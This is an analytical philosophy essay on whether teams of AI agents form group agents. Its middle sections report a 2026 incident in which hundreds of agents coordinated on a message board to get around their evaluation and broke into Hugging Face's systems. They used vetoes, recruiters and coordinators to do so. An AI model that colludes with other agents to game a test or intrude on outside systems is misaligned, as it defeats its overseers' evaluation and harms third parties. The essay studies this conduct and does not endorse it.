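| Motivational states | The question and the code that sends the order | Separate instructions for each component | The lead's plan | The shared task and rules |
| Decision procedure | Counting votes | The fixed order of steps | The lead's judgement | Checking entries and settling disputes |
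| Notices the conflict | No, though some models may | Only if a developer added the right check | Sometimes | Yes, if the checks cover it |
| Repairs it and recalls batch 14 | No | Only if the check can send work back | Yes, if the lead notices | Yes, if the agents follow the record |
| Functional account | Not a group agent | Not a group agent without such checks | An agent, but probably only the lead | A group agent, within a narrow range of tasks |
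| Interpretivist account | Not a group agent | Not a group agent | Ascribing the goal to the lead predicts as well | A group agent, if predictions hold in varied cases |
| Enactive account | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |

The ensemble does not meet the functional conditions for agency, because nothing makes its answer to one question fit its answer to the next. Its answers would contradict each other as readily as those of the panel of software reviewers. This would still be true if someone connected the ensemble to a stream of files and regarded it as one simple machine with five sensors, similar to the table-tidying robot that Pettit counts as an agent.

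When the dates in the file match, an interpretivist can't tell the architectures apart, because all four would probably recall the right batch. An observer could predict this by assuming that each system wants to remove the contaminated peanut butter. If the laboratory has misread the label, an observer who makes the same assumption would expect a recall of batch 14, but the ensemble and the pipeline recall batch 41.

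The observer can predict that the orchestrator will recall batch 14 by considering only what the lead knows and wants. With the peers, the record is a better guide than what any one agent knows and wants. The laboratory agent has read only the laboratory's report, so on its own it would help recall batch 41. An observer who ascribes the view in the record to the group will correctly expect the laboratory agent to help recall batch 14, but one file isn't enough to justify the ascription.

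All four systems fail the enactive conditions for the same reason the translation business with a human operator does. The company keeps them running, and a mistaken recall doesn't threaten the system that made it. Architecture makes little difference here. A self-funding pipeline would come closer to meeting the conditions than a group of peers whose owner paid the bills.

### Does it matter that the cooperation is scripted?

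La Malfa and colleagues would question whether most of these systems contain agents that interact. In older research on multi-agent systems, an intelligent agent reacts to its environment, takes the initiative, and interacts socially with other agents by competing, negotiating or cooperating. They grant that language models can do the first two. But companies train them to answer users, not one another, so an orchestrator, a workflow or a prompt has to make them cooperate.

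Some of their evidence comes from surveys of the field. Agents in the world usually act at their own pace, without waiting for a signal, but in a literature of more than 1,400 articles, the researchers found only 22 works that modelled or discussed such interactions between language models. They also examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, and only a few defined a clear way to measure it. In Camel, a popular framework, one model was supposed to direct a task and another to carry it out, but they sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in an endless exchange of messages.

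They acknowledge the reply that orchestrators and workflows are enough to coordinate complex tasks without social training. That reply concerns usefulness, and a better one for group agency is that members don't need to be sociable. Bees don't negotiate, and much of what clerks do in a company follows a script somebody else wrote. French's organizational chart is such a script. A script is compatible with group agency if it lets one component's discoveries change what the others do.

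Their criticism is more damaging to the claim that an orchestrator leads a team. If all the cooperation comes from the lead's instructions, we have no reason to look for an agent beyond the lead. They also argue that language models tend to merge everything they have read without distinguishing what they know from what others know, so a lead may lose track of who reported what. This might help explain why leads so rarely notice conflicts between workers, though *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* did not test that explanation.

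### What can performance tell us about agency?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and AG2, a successor to AutoGen. With help from six human experts, they identified 14 types of failure, and their dataset contains records of 1,642 runs. The failures come from the system's design, weak checking of results, or misalignment between agents, for example when one agent ignores what another has told it or withholds information another needs. La Malfa and colleagues put the share of failures due to misalignment between agents at 37 per cent.

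Misalignment between agents resembles the failure in the peanut butter case, where one component has information that doesn't change what another does. But the figure is a share of the failures, so it doesn't measure how often the systems noticed a conflict and repaired it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail less often.

Kim and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of single agents and different kinds of team, giving each the same computing budget. They tested nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. The table shows how far each kind of team scored above or below a single agent on two of the task sets.

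| Team | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | +57% | −70.0% |
| Agents under an orchestrator | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Peers who debate | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Orchestrator with some links between peers | +73.1% | −39.1% |

Averaged over all six sets, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents. Financial analysis suits a team because separate agents can study a company's filings, its operations and news about its regulators. The steps in the planning tasks have to be done in order. To build a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and built the wall. In a team, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

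The most relevant result is that a system of independent agents scored 57 per cent higher than a single agent on the financial test. These agents never communicated, and the last step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the system would have passed contradictory findings straight to the user. A team can therefore do very well without anything that could count as a point of view of its own.

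The same caution applies to Anthropic's report that its research system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on an internal test. In one example, the system had to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Subagents can search for these separately, and their findings rarely need reconciling. Anthropic also found that the amount of text the models processed explained 80 per cent of the variation in results on a public test of web browsing. Its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat, which may account for much of the gain.

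Another of Kim and colleagues' results is less relevant to agency than it looks. They estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, which seems to show that orchestrators catch contradictions. But these factors measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from records of the runs. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. Error growth also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

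Poor performance isn't good evidence against group agency either. A committee that took a week to build the stone wall would be inefficient, but it could still have a consistent view of the wall and a plan for finishing it. The amount of text a team uses also doesn't show whether it is a group agent. When teams built web applications in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the least text in teams of about eight. A team of thirty could still be a group agent, even though each member would use more text.

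An experimenter who wants evidence about agency should give a system pairs of files that differ in one detail, such as the date the factory made batch 41. If the system recalls batch 41 when the dates match and batch 14 when they don't, the experimenter can switch off the part that seems responsible, such as the program that compares entries in the peers' record, and run the pairs again. If the peers now recall batch 41 every time, their earlier success depended on how the record combined their findings. An average score on files without conflicts could be the same with or without that program.

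## Did the AI agents on the 2026 message board form a group agent?

In the peanut butter case, the program that checks the peers' record specifies how they settle a dispute. In July 2026, a far larger number of AI agents organized themselves without any such design. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity exercises to do separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, cooperated to get around the evaluation, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

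The fullest account of how the agents were organized is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts.

### How the agents organized themselves

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. In total, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

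The agents soon developed conventions to avoid interfering with one another's work. They posted HOLD to make others wait and VETO to stop a plan, and they named an "owner" for a job or a shared resource. Some agents also acted as coordinators. The most prominent in the first days was called PHASEONE, which took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board and then sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that PHASEONE sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July. Agents often passed on parts of the work it gave them. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE.

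Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own exercise but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had nearly used up their computing budget. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and later tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, and the first agent apparently decided to go ahead.

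Cooperation also broke down at times. One agent found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off something it hadn't intended.

These stories are less certain than the message count. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The investigators also had the transcripts searched for team structures, the search most relevant to group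 agency, but didn't have time to read much of the result. They could not query the internal model behind most of the agents. OpenAI set the period, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note.

### Did the board hold beliefs?

The best evidence of representational states comes from the agents' attempts to explain why their workspaces sometimes restarted without warning and lost recent work. An early hypothesis on the board was that a shortage of memory caused the restarts. It lost support when agents reported restarts that had happened with plenty of memory free. Other agents predicted when the next restarts would come and were wrong. Eventually one agent set up an automatic log to collect better data. Another piece of the record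 is that one agent found messages it had written but did not remember, because a restart had wiped that part of its history.

So the shared record could outlast a member's memory, and new evidence could change what agents wrote in it. But scientists also correct one another in journals, and hardly anyone thinks a journal's readers form a single agent. The message board also lacked the rule from the peanut butter case for holding back work that relied on disputed entries, and each agent decided for itself which posts to trust.

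The most influential view on the board was the false belief that the evaluation would examine how the agents had reached their answers, so that even a correct answer might fail. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check. An observer who ascribed this belief to the board could have predicted that the agents would keep working for days after they had a way to produce correct answers. But the agents seem to have held the belief individually, since they had read the same research paper or one another's posts about it, and ascribing it to each of them gives the same prediction. The case for a group agent would be stronger if a conclusion that none of the agents held had guided them, like the city's conclusion that it must close its bridge, but the investigation reports nothing of that kind.

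### A common goal or a thousand copies?

Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could complete in the intended way, and they wanted a general way to pass anyway. This could be one goal of the whole board, or a goal that each agent had separately, just as each person in the park wants to get out of the rain.

The investigators had an AI agent classify 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

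| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the evaluation or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought it would help with their own exercise, or at least with similar ones, and only a quarter were doing a job the group had given them.

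The agents that risked failing are harder to explain this way. In the payroll team example, one sign of a common goal was that a programmer would give up a fix that served its own tests, and these agents gave up more than that. Still, the recruiters looked for agents with little to lose, and several volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. One with a very large budget left reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another dropped its experiment minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own exercise too high for what the others would learn.

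An agent that gives some weight to its peers' success, and usually more to its own, would behave like this. Many such agents can act jointly even if the board has no goal of its own. The agents on the board were not simply trading favours either. METR found few explicit exchanges of favours and noticed no agents that relied on others' work while doing nothing useful in return.

Observers have also disagreed about what the goal was. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three accounts. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were looking for solutions, METR found that they were most often curious about the scoring, and OpenAI reported that most already had the correct answer. If solutions had been the goal, the agents that already had the answer should have stopped, so curiosity about the scoring fits their conduct better. But each agent could also have had that motive separately.

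### Who decided?

Small teams on the board sometimes had something like a decision procedure. One team kept a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a second member looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced that it would restore the file, waited for a veto, and restored it when none came. When the owner returned, it thanked the second member for taking over.

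In another case, an agent wanted to email a stranger to request access to some data, and first asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as improper, and the first dropped the plan. Here the convention predicts the first agent's behavior better than its original plan does, though an agent that asks for permission probably already has some doubts.

Nothing similar determined what the board as a whole would do. On 11 July the share of agents working on the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The investigators describe no vote and no general order. Hundreds of agents changed what they were doing after one agent reported a success and another confirmed it. Under French's rules for recognizing a company's decisions, the board made no decision to attack, because no post or show of hands counted as one.

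PHASEONE did not make the decision on the others' behalf, as the spokesperson of Hobbes's merchants would have done. Other agents sent about nine tenths of the assignments even while PHASEONE was active. PHASEONE was not a main coordinator of the attack, and it seems to have lost interest when the attack failed to produce what it had hoped for. No human directed the agents either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the incident as days of sustained, coordinated work by agents acting on their own, and quotes OpenAI's description of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

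Pettit would not insist on a director, since he accepts beehives as agents. The robots that chose between two sites had no director, but they reliably came to favour the better site because they all applied the same rule. On the message board, some agents waited for a veto and respected a HOLD, while others allowed only 40 seconds for a veto or wrote over work that a HOLD protected. These conventions often prevented accidents, but they did not reliably turn disagreement into a single course of action.

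### Who belonged?

It is also unclear who the members were. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any that came across the board could post there. Some read about the attack and refused to join. *Deviant Machines* quotes one that called it "clearly unethical". Such an agent might count as a member of the group on the board but not of the group behind the attack, or as a non-member that had only read a post. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, and an earlier board existed alongside the main one.

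For most of the week, nobody could be sure who had written a post, because any agent could use any name. After the accidental impersonation, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that two messages came from the same author. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published the necessary keys, and they had signed 429 messages. But the signatures did not settle which agents belonged to the group or which could make commitments for the others.

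Agents with the same exercise sometimes worked as a team, and these teams had clearer boundaries than the board. The members who looked after the shared file, for example, knew who its owner was. A few small, short-lived group agents may therefore have formed on the board, as firms form inside a market, with the board serving only as the place where they met. One anecdote, selected by an AI reader, is not enough to show that the team with the file was a group agent. We would also need to know whether it handled other surprises as well as it handled the owner's absence.

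### Grinbaum's reading

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishes the message board, which only stores text, from what he calls the Board, a social entity that the agents created by using the message board. He points to four features of the Board. Nobody set it up deliberately. It persists while individual agents come and go. It is one entity but contains different roles, such as owners, coordinators and recruiters. Agents also treat its demands as reasons to act, as one did when another agent held it to its promise to run an experiment.

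He calls this self-transcendence. The agents produce an order through many small exchanges and then face that order as an outside constraint. He treats the agents' written reasoning as a record of the reasons they gave, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

Grinbaum argues that these features establish "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". He thinks the Board falls short of corporate agency because its boundaries are porous, it has no unified procedure for forming decisions, and no institution could hold it responsible. The evidence on decisions and membership supports him on all three points.

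Grinbaum is also right that describing the Board as a sum of separate behaviours would leave something out. An agent that keeps a promise under pressure is responding to a commitment, and we can't explain what it does from its original exercise alone. But this doesn't bring the Board much closer to being an agent. Grinbaum compares its autonomy with that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. A latecomer to a bakery has to join the end of the queue, but the queue has no beliefs or goals. So the Board could have norms, roles and a kind of authority and still be an aggregate, as long as no further agent acts through it.

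The paper's title refers to a story in the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text, in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum thinks that people make sense of a gradual process by imagining a founding act like this, much as Rousseau imagined a social contract. The agents swore no oath, yet within days of METR's report, journalists were describing hundreds of them as a single collective, a "hive mind" or a "hierarchical quasi-government". Since people so easily come to see many agents as one, the fact that journalists did so is poor evidence that these agents formed a group agent.

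### Did the Board outlast its members?

Grinbaum claims that the Board's conventions, projects and assignments survived changes of membership. The handover to PHASEONE supports this claim. The Board's founder had little time left when PHASEONE, an agent with the same exercise and a larger budget, appeared. The founder passed on its notes so that PHASEONE could continue the research.

A harder test came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone, and work on the attack fell sharply. METR attributes the fall to these exits and a lack of useful results. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

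If work stopped because the coordinators had gone, the attack depended on particular agents and the Board could not replace them. If it stopped because the attack had taught the agents nothing about the scoring, they gave up an unpromising plan, as a sensible group agent might. We can't tell which happened from the total number of messages, since it would have dropped anyway when so many senders disappeared. The number of vacant jobs that the surviving agents took over would be better evidence.

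Some of the agents' activity and conventions continued. On 13 July a different agent became an important coordinator, and the remaining agents returned to one of their earlier projects. After the period of the investigation, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. At least one convention therefore outlived many of the agents that began it, but slang also outlives its speakers without making them a group agent. The evidence doesn't fully support Grinbaum's claim as it applies to the assignments. None of this rules out a group agent that lasted only from 8 to 12 July, since a group agent can be short-lived, as a jury is. But it does mean that persistence can't make up for the missing decision procedure.

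In an earlier episode that resembles persistence, new agents probably came up with the idea of a message board again. Agents had been using a board in June. In early July OpenAI replaced the service they were using, which erased their messages. *Deviant Machines* describes the agents of 8 July as re-establishing the board, but they had no messages from the old board to work from, and the founder of the new one didn't know that other agents had started a board about five hours earlier.

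### Would similar agents have done this anyway?

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all had the same type of exercise. Copies of a model in similar difficulties are likely to try similar things, so much of what looks like organization could be agents independently arriving at the same behaviour. This fits the fact that agents invented message boards repeatedly. It also fits the history of mailboxes, folders in which agents left messages for one another. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea, and this time other agents adopted it. Agents also understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense alone. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing the same or similar work.

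In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuild reported incidents offline and compare each with a control that lacks only the suspected cause. Agents built on five models from four companies made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, and in at most 1 per cent of control runs. So similar circumstances can lead different models to make the same mistake. But the figures combine 96 incidents of many kinds and don't show whether such agents would also organize themselves.

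Similarity alone can't explain why hundreds of agents turned to the attack within hours, since they had started at different times and had been working on different projects. They changed course because of what they read. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, compare this to an epidemic, in which an agent that would rarely think of a harmful shortcut itself may adopt one from another agent. In their tests of four model setups, agents did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of cases in which they took over work already on a harmful course. They tested only single handovers, not chains of them. They also caution that agents could converge on one board through hidden communication, common inputs or independent discovery, so the convergence alone doesn't show how they found it.

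An epidemic spreads through many carriers without any agent directing it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduced parts of the incident, similarly traces the damage to a combination of misbehaviours, some of which were not serious on their own. Neither the epidemic comparison nor the study's account explains why agents divided labour, obeyed vetoes and kept promises. To explain that, we need joint action, and perhaps group agency in some of the teams, but the evidence so far doesn't require us to treat all 1,200 agents as a single agent.

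Researchers could learn more by running an experiment in a sealed environment. They could replace some of the agents with models from other companies and see whether the replacements took over the vacant jobs and respected a HOLD. They could also plant a false finding on the board and see whether the agents corrected it and told everyone who had relied on it. Closely reproducing the incident would require the internal model, which OpenAI deactivated afterward and closed even to its own researchers.

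## Is group agency a matter of degree?

The agents on the 2026 message board kept promises and obeyed vetoes but had no reliable way of turning disagreement into one course of action, so the board is an intermediate case. That alone doesn't show that group agency comes in degrees. We might hesitate over a collective for any of four reasons:

- It meets a condition only to some extent. For example, it repairs a third of the contradictions in its records.
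- It meets some conditions well and others badly. A court may reason very consistently while depending on the state for its money.
- The term "group agent" is vague, so its meaning doesn't settle every case.
- We don't have enough evidence about what the collective does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes doubt caused by missing evidence from doubt caused by a vague word. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and count him as obese if it is over 30. If she is still in doubt, she can find out how much of his weight is muscle. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry could settle the matter, and then the uncertainty comes from the concept of obesity.

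The message board involved both kinds of uncertainty. After many agents stopped running at once on 12 July, someone with all the transcripts could have counted how many of their jobs the remaining agents took over. But if the count had been 40 out of 100, more counting would not have shown whether 40 was enough for the group to have continued as a single agent.

### From ten chatbots to an AI firm

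Suppose a company sells walking holidays on an island through ten copies of a chatbot. Each copy talks to its own customers and has no information about the others. One sells places on the Sunday ferry while another tells customers there is no Sunday ferry. Nobody would call the ten a group agent. A developer then adds five features, one at a time, until the chatbots run the business together.

| Feature added | What changes | The same feature without a group agent |
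|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | All ten use one file, which now contains both claims about the ferry | A visitors' book |
| Common goal | Each chatbot has to help get all the customers to the island within one budget | Football fans who all want their team to win |
| Conflict repair | A program flags contradictory entries, and a free chatbot checks them with the ferry company | An address book that flags duplicates for its owner to fix |
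| Binding decisions | The chatbots vote on matters such as moving Sunday's customers to Saturday, and a filter blocks bookings that go against the result | Two drivers who toss a coin for a parking space and keep to the result |
| Control of membership | The chatbots decide when to start new copies and which ones to shut down | A party whose guests decide whom else to let in |

The finished firm is at least as good a candidate for group agency as the peers who shared a record in the peanut butter case. But none of the five features is enough by itself. Even the filter isn't enough, because engineers can put one around a single chatbot. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes such a filter, called shielding, in which a program overrides any action outside a specification.

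No single step turns the chatbots into a group agent. The group needs several features together, and whichever one is added last seems to make the difference. On List and Pettit's functional account, conflict repair is the obvious candidate for a decisive step, because it gives the group a consistent view. But until decisions were binding, a chatbot could ignore the corrected file and keep selling places on a ferry that doesn't run. If the developer had made decisions binding first, the chatbots would have had to follow contradictory votes until conflict repair was added, and conflict repair would then have seemed to complete the agent.

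Control of membership matters less on the functional account, since a court can count as a group agent without choosing its own judges. Enactivists would care more about such control, but even after all five steps they would ask whether the firm could keep going without the company that owns it.

### Is there a line somewhere in the series?

One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that a million grains are not a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that this puzzle needs a series in which neighbours differ only slightly. The five steps above are too large, but we can divide one of them. Suppose the chatbots already have the other four features, and their file can contain 100 kinds of contradiction, about ferries, prices, allergies and so on. The developer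 adds a check for one kind at a time. It is hard to believe that a check for misspelt hotel names could turn an aggregate into an agent. But if no single check can do so, a hundred checks apparently can't either.

Epistemicists reply that one check does create the agent, though we can't know which. According to Timothy Williamson, the boundary of a vague word depends on how speakers are disposed to use it, in a way that nobody can work out. If the line were at the 62nd check, someone who guessed right about a firm with 62 checks would only have been lucky, because she would probably have said the same about a firm with 61. This view keeps ordinary logic intact, but it is less convincing for group agents than for baldness. Few people have applied "group agent" to a collective of AI systems, and those who have don't agree, so their usage is unlikely to have fixed an exact line.

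Supervaluationists think there is a range of borderline cases. If every reasonable way of making "group agent" precise puts the line somewhere between 50 and 80 checks, then a firm with 90 checks is a group agent, because it counts as one wherever we draw the line, and a firm with 10 is not. The claim that a firm with 60 is a group agent is neither true nor false. It is still true that some check makes the difference, because one does on every precise definition, but no single check does so on all of them. This fits our inability to find the decisive check, though many people find it odd that "some check makes the difference" can be true when it is true of no particular check. The ends of the range are also unclear, because a line at 49 might be reasonable too.

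On degree theories, the claim that the firm is an agent becomes truer as the developer adds checks. If we say that it is true to degree 0.60 with 60 checks and 0.61 with 61, then on one standard logic each step of the paradox is true to degree 0.99. Each step lowers the conclusion's degree of truth by 0.01, so after a hundred steps it has fallen from 1 to 0. The numbers are hard to justify, because no fact about the firm supports choosing 0.60 instead of 0.55.

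Diana Raffman gives a contextualist explanation of how somebody judges the cases in order. At some point the person switches from saying "aggregate" to saying "agent". Raffman suggests that at that moment the person also becomes disposed to reclassify the last few cases they called aggregates, so they never classify two neighbouring cases differently from a single point of view. Critics object that this explains how people classify things but doesn't solve the paradox.

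The most plausible of these replies for group agents seems to be that there is a range of borderline cases. The underlying property can still come in degrees, since the share of contradictions that a firm repairs can rise steadily whether or not the word "agent" has an exact limit. A precise term can also describe a graded property. For example, "above 50 degrees" has no borderline cases, even though water warms gradually.

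### Why one score can mislead

If the underlying property is graded, it is tempting to give each collective a mark for each condition and combine the marks. Suppose two teams of AI agents receive these marks out of 1:

| | Accurate records | Pursues its goal | Repairs contradictions | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Team Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

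Team P counts as more of an agent than Team Q if we average their scores on the conditions, but less of one if we compare their lowest scores. Averaging lets P's good records make up for the contradictions it leaves unresolved. Using the lowest score doesn't, which makes sense if every condition is necessary. But someone worried about how much harm a team could do might care most about accurate records and steady pursuit of a goal, and so rank P higher.

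Choosing different weights doesn't remove the problem. If repairing contradictions gets a weight of w and the other two conditions share the rest, P scores 0.9 − 0.7w and Q always scores 0.6. P is ahead when w is below 3/7, and Q is ahead when it is above. The marks are also uncertain. Changing every 0.6 in the table to 0.7 would keep all the marks in the same order but give Q the higher average.

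In practice, a collection of AI systems is likely to meet some conditions for group agency better than others, because an arrangement that helps with one condition may hinder another. *OrgAgent* (2026), which presents a framework for organizing AI agents like a company, contrasts flat organizations with hierarchies. Flat organizations are flexible and have short lines of communication, but control is weak. Hierarchies have clearer roles and stronger supervision. Pettit emphasizes flexibility and French emphasizes structure, so they might rank the same two teams differently.

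Some comparisons don't depend on the formula. A team with marks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 does at least as well as P and Q on every condition, so any sensible rule will rank it above both. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs have a ranking and others, like P and Q, have none. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes this approach to agency in living things, comparing systems by adding or removing particular relations between their parts. It warns against reading the result as a single scale and notes that more parts or levels don't automatically mean more agency.

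Prediction errors like those in the voting simulation don't provide a neutral scale either, because they depend on which changes the experimenter tries. Reporting each mark separately is safer. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who profile AI systems by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

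### Kinds of agency without a common scale

Fourie thinks such profiles leave out what type of agency a system has. His typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He considers three of the eight possible combinations conventional, three contested and two controversial. It is conventional to say that a corporation has collective, legal, non-human agency, but contested whether it also has moral agency. For a single AI system, even legal agency is controversial.

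This explains some disagreements that would be hard to see if we treated group agency as a scale. If the walking-holiday firm became a registered company, it could make contracts in its own name, so it would have legal agency by convention. Whether anyone could blame it for stranding a customer would be a separate question, and more checks on its file might not bring it closer to being blameworthy.

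But Fourie's typology does little to help us decide whether a collective is an agent at all. Pettit sees agency in a beehive, but that agency is neither moral nor legal, because a beehive has no duties and doesn't sign contracts.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason to expect different kinds of group agency. It describes collectives of AI agents as a partial analogue of human organizations. Both divide work into roles, develop routines and produce results that no member could have produced alone. But human organizations also depend on trust, identity and accountability, whereas an AI reviewer is careful because of its instructions and information, not because it belongs to a profession. If one kind of agency requires members to trust one another, the ten chatbots may have none of it, however well they coordinate. They could still have the kind that List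 and Pettit describe, which doesn't require trust.

### Does the answer depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can't say whether any system is an agent until we have made some choices that the system doesn't make for us. They start from the enactive conditions of Barandiaran and his co-authors, but treat adaptivity as a condition of its own. A reference frame settles four matters:

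- **The boundary.** An observer could include the program that checks the chatbots' file, or treat it as a tool, much as one can count a blind man's stick as part of him or leave it out.
- **The source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't originate its fall. For less obvious cases, the answer can depend on which variables a causal model includes.
- **The goal.** We can ascribe a goal to anything, even Dennett's lectern, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
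- **Adaptation.** A chatbot that follows a fixed rule gives different answers to different questions. One observer may call this adapting, while another requires the rule itself to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof and a method for choosing frames to later work. They hold that a system either has or lacks agency within a frame, though they allow that others might develop a graded account. So two people can disagree about the walking-holiday firm because they use different frames, even if neither believes in degrees of agency.

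Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But an answer can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger asleep on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither speed depends on anyone's preferences. Similarly, once we fix the firm's boundary, the goal, the variables in the model and what counts as adapting, we can cancel the Saturday ferry and find out whether the firm gets its customers to the island another way.

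The comparison with speed is limited, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another and nobody has similar rules for agency. But some frames for agency are plainly worse than others. Drawing a boundary around four of the chatbots and a lighthouse, for example, would help us predict very little. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to choose a frame, which would bring back the intentional stance. "Arbitrary" is therefore too strong a word for these choices, since we can have good reasons for them.

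Whether a collective counts as an agent can also depend on which sensible frame is used. The ten separate chatbots fail to count as a group agent under almost every such frame. The finished firm counts under many, but not under an enactive frame that requires it to support itself. When the answer depends on the frame, anyone who calls a collective an agent should say which frame they are using.

Kagan and colleagues instead look at how a system processes information. They distinguish systems that only react, systems with memory but fixed rules, and systems whose rules change through their own activity, and they propose that only the third kind can be agents. They mean this as a necessary condition, so a group could meet it without being an agent. Applying the condition may also require a frame. For example, they describe on/off thermostats as systems without memory, but list "bang-bang" thermostats,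 which also switch fully on or off, among those with internal states. The difference may be whether the modeller counts the last position of the switch as a state.

Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, takes a middle position, on which agents are real but their reality depends on a perspective, though not an external one. Agency would then not depend on who is observing. For a collective, though, it is unclear how we could identify an internal perspective without first deciding that the collective is an agent.

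Fixing a frame doesn't remove vagueness. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases. Similarly, two observers who agree on every part of a frame may still be unsure whether a firm counts as a group agent if it finds another route for 60 of its 100 customers and strands the rest.

### Drawing a line for a purpose

People often have to give a yes-or-no answer about something that comes in degrees. Doctors can stipulate a body mass index of 30 as the cut-off for obesity without believing that anything important changes between 29.9 and 30.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such stipulations by how simple and fruitful they are and how well they preserve ordinary usage, not by whether they are true.

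Suppose a developer runs many teams of AI agents and has to decide which to test as a whole, in addition to testing each member. A group test costs 20,000 dollars, and a serious failure costs 1 million. Experience shows that a group test prevents a serious failure 5 times in 100 for teams that repair at least half of the contradictions planted in their records and whose members act on the result, and once in 100 for other teams. Testing therefore avoids an average of 50,000 dollars in losses for each team that meets both conditions and 10,000 for each of the others, so the developer should test only the teams that meet both.

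The rule is simple, and it puts ten unconnected chatbots below the line and the finished walking-holiday firm above it. Any line will separate some similar teams, such as one that repairs 49 per cent of its contradictions and one that repairs 51, but the developer needs a rule that its staff can apply. The evidence supports saying only that a team above the line "needs a group test". Calling the team an agent would be misleading, since someone might take this to mean that it can bear the blame when something goes wrong.

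A court deciding who must pay for a failure would need a different threshold, perhaps one that depends on whether the team controls any money. The developer should also lower its own threshold if teams just below it begin to cause expensive failures, even though the developer will have learned nothing new about what "agent" means.
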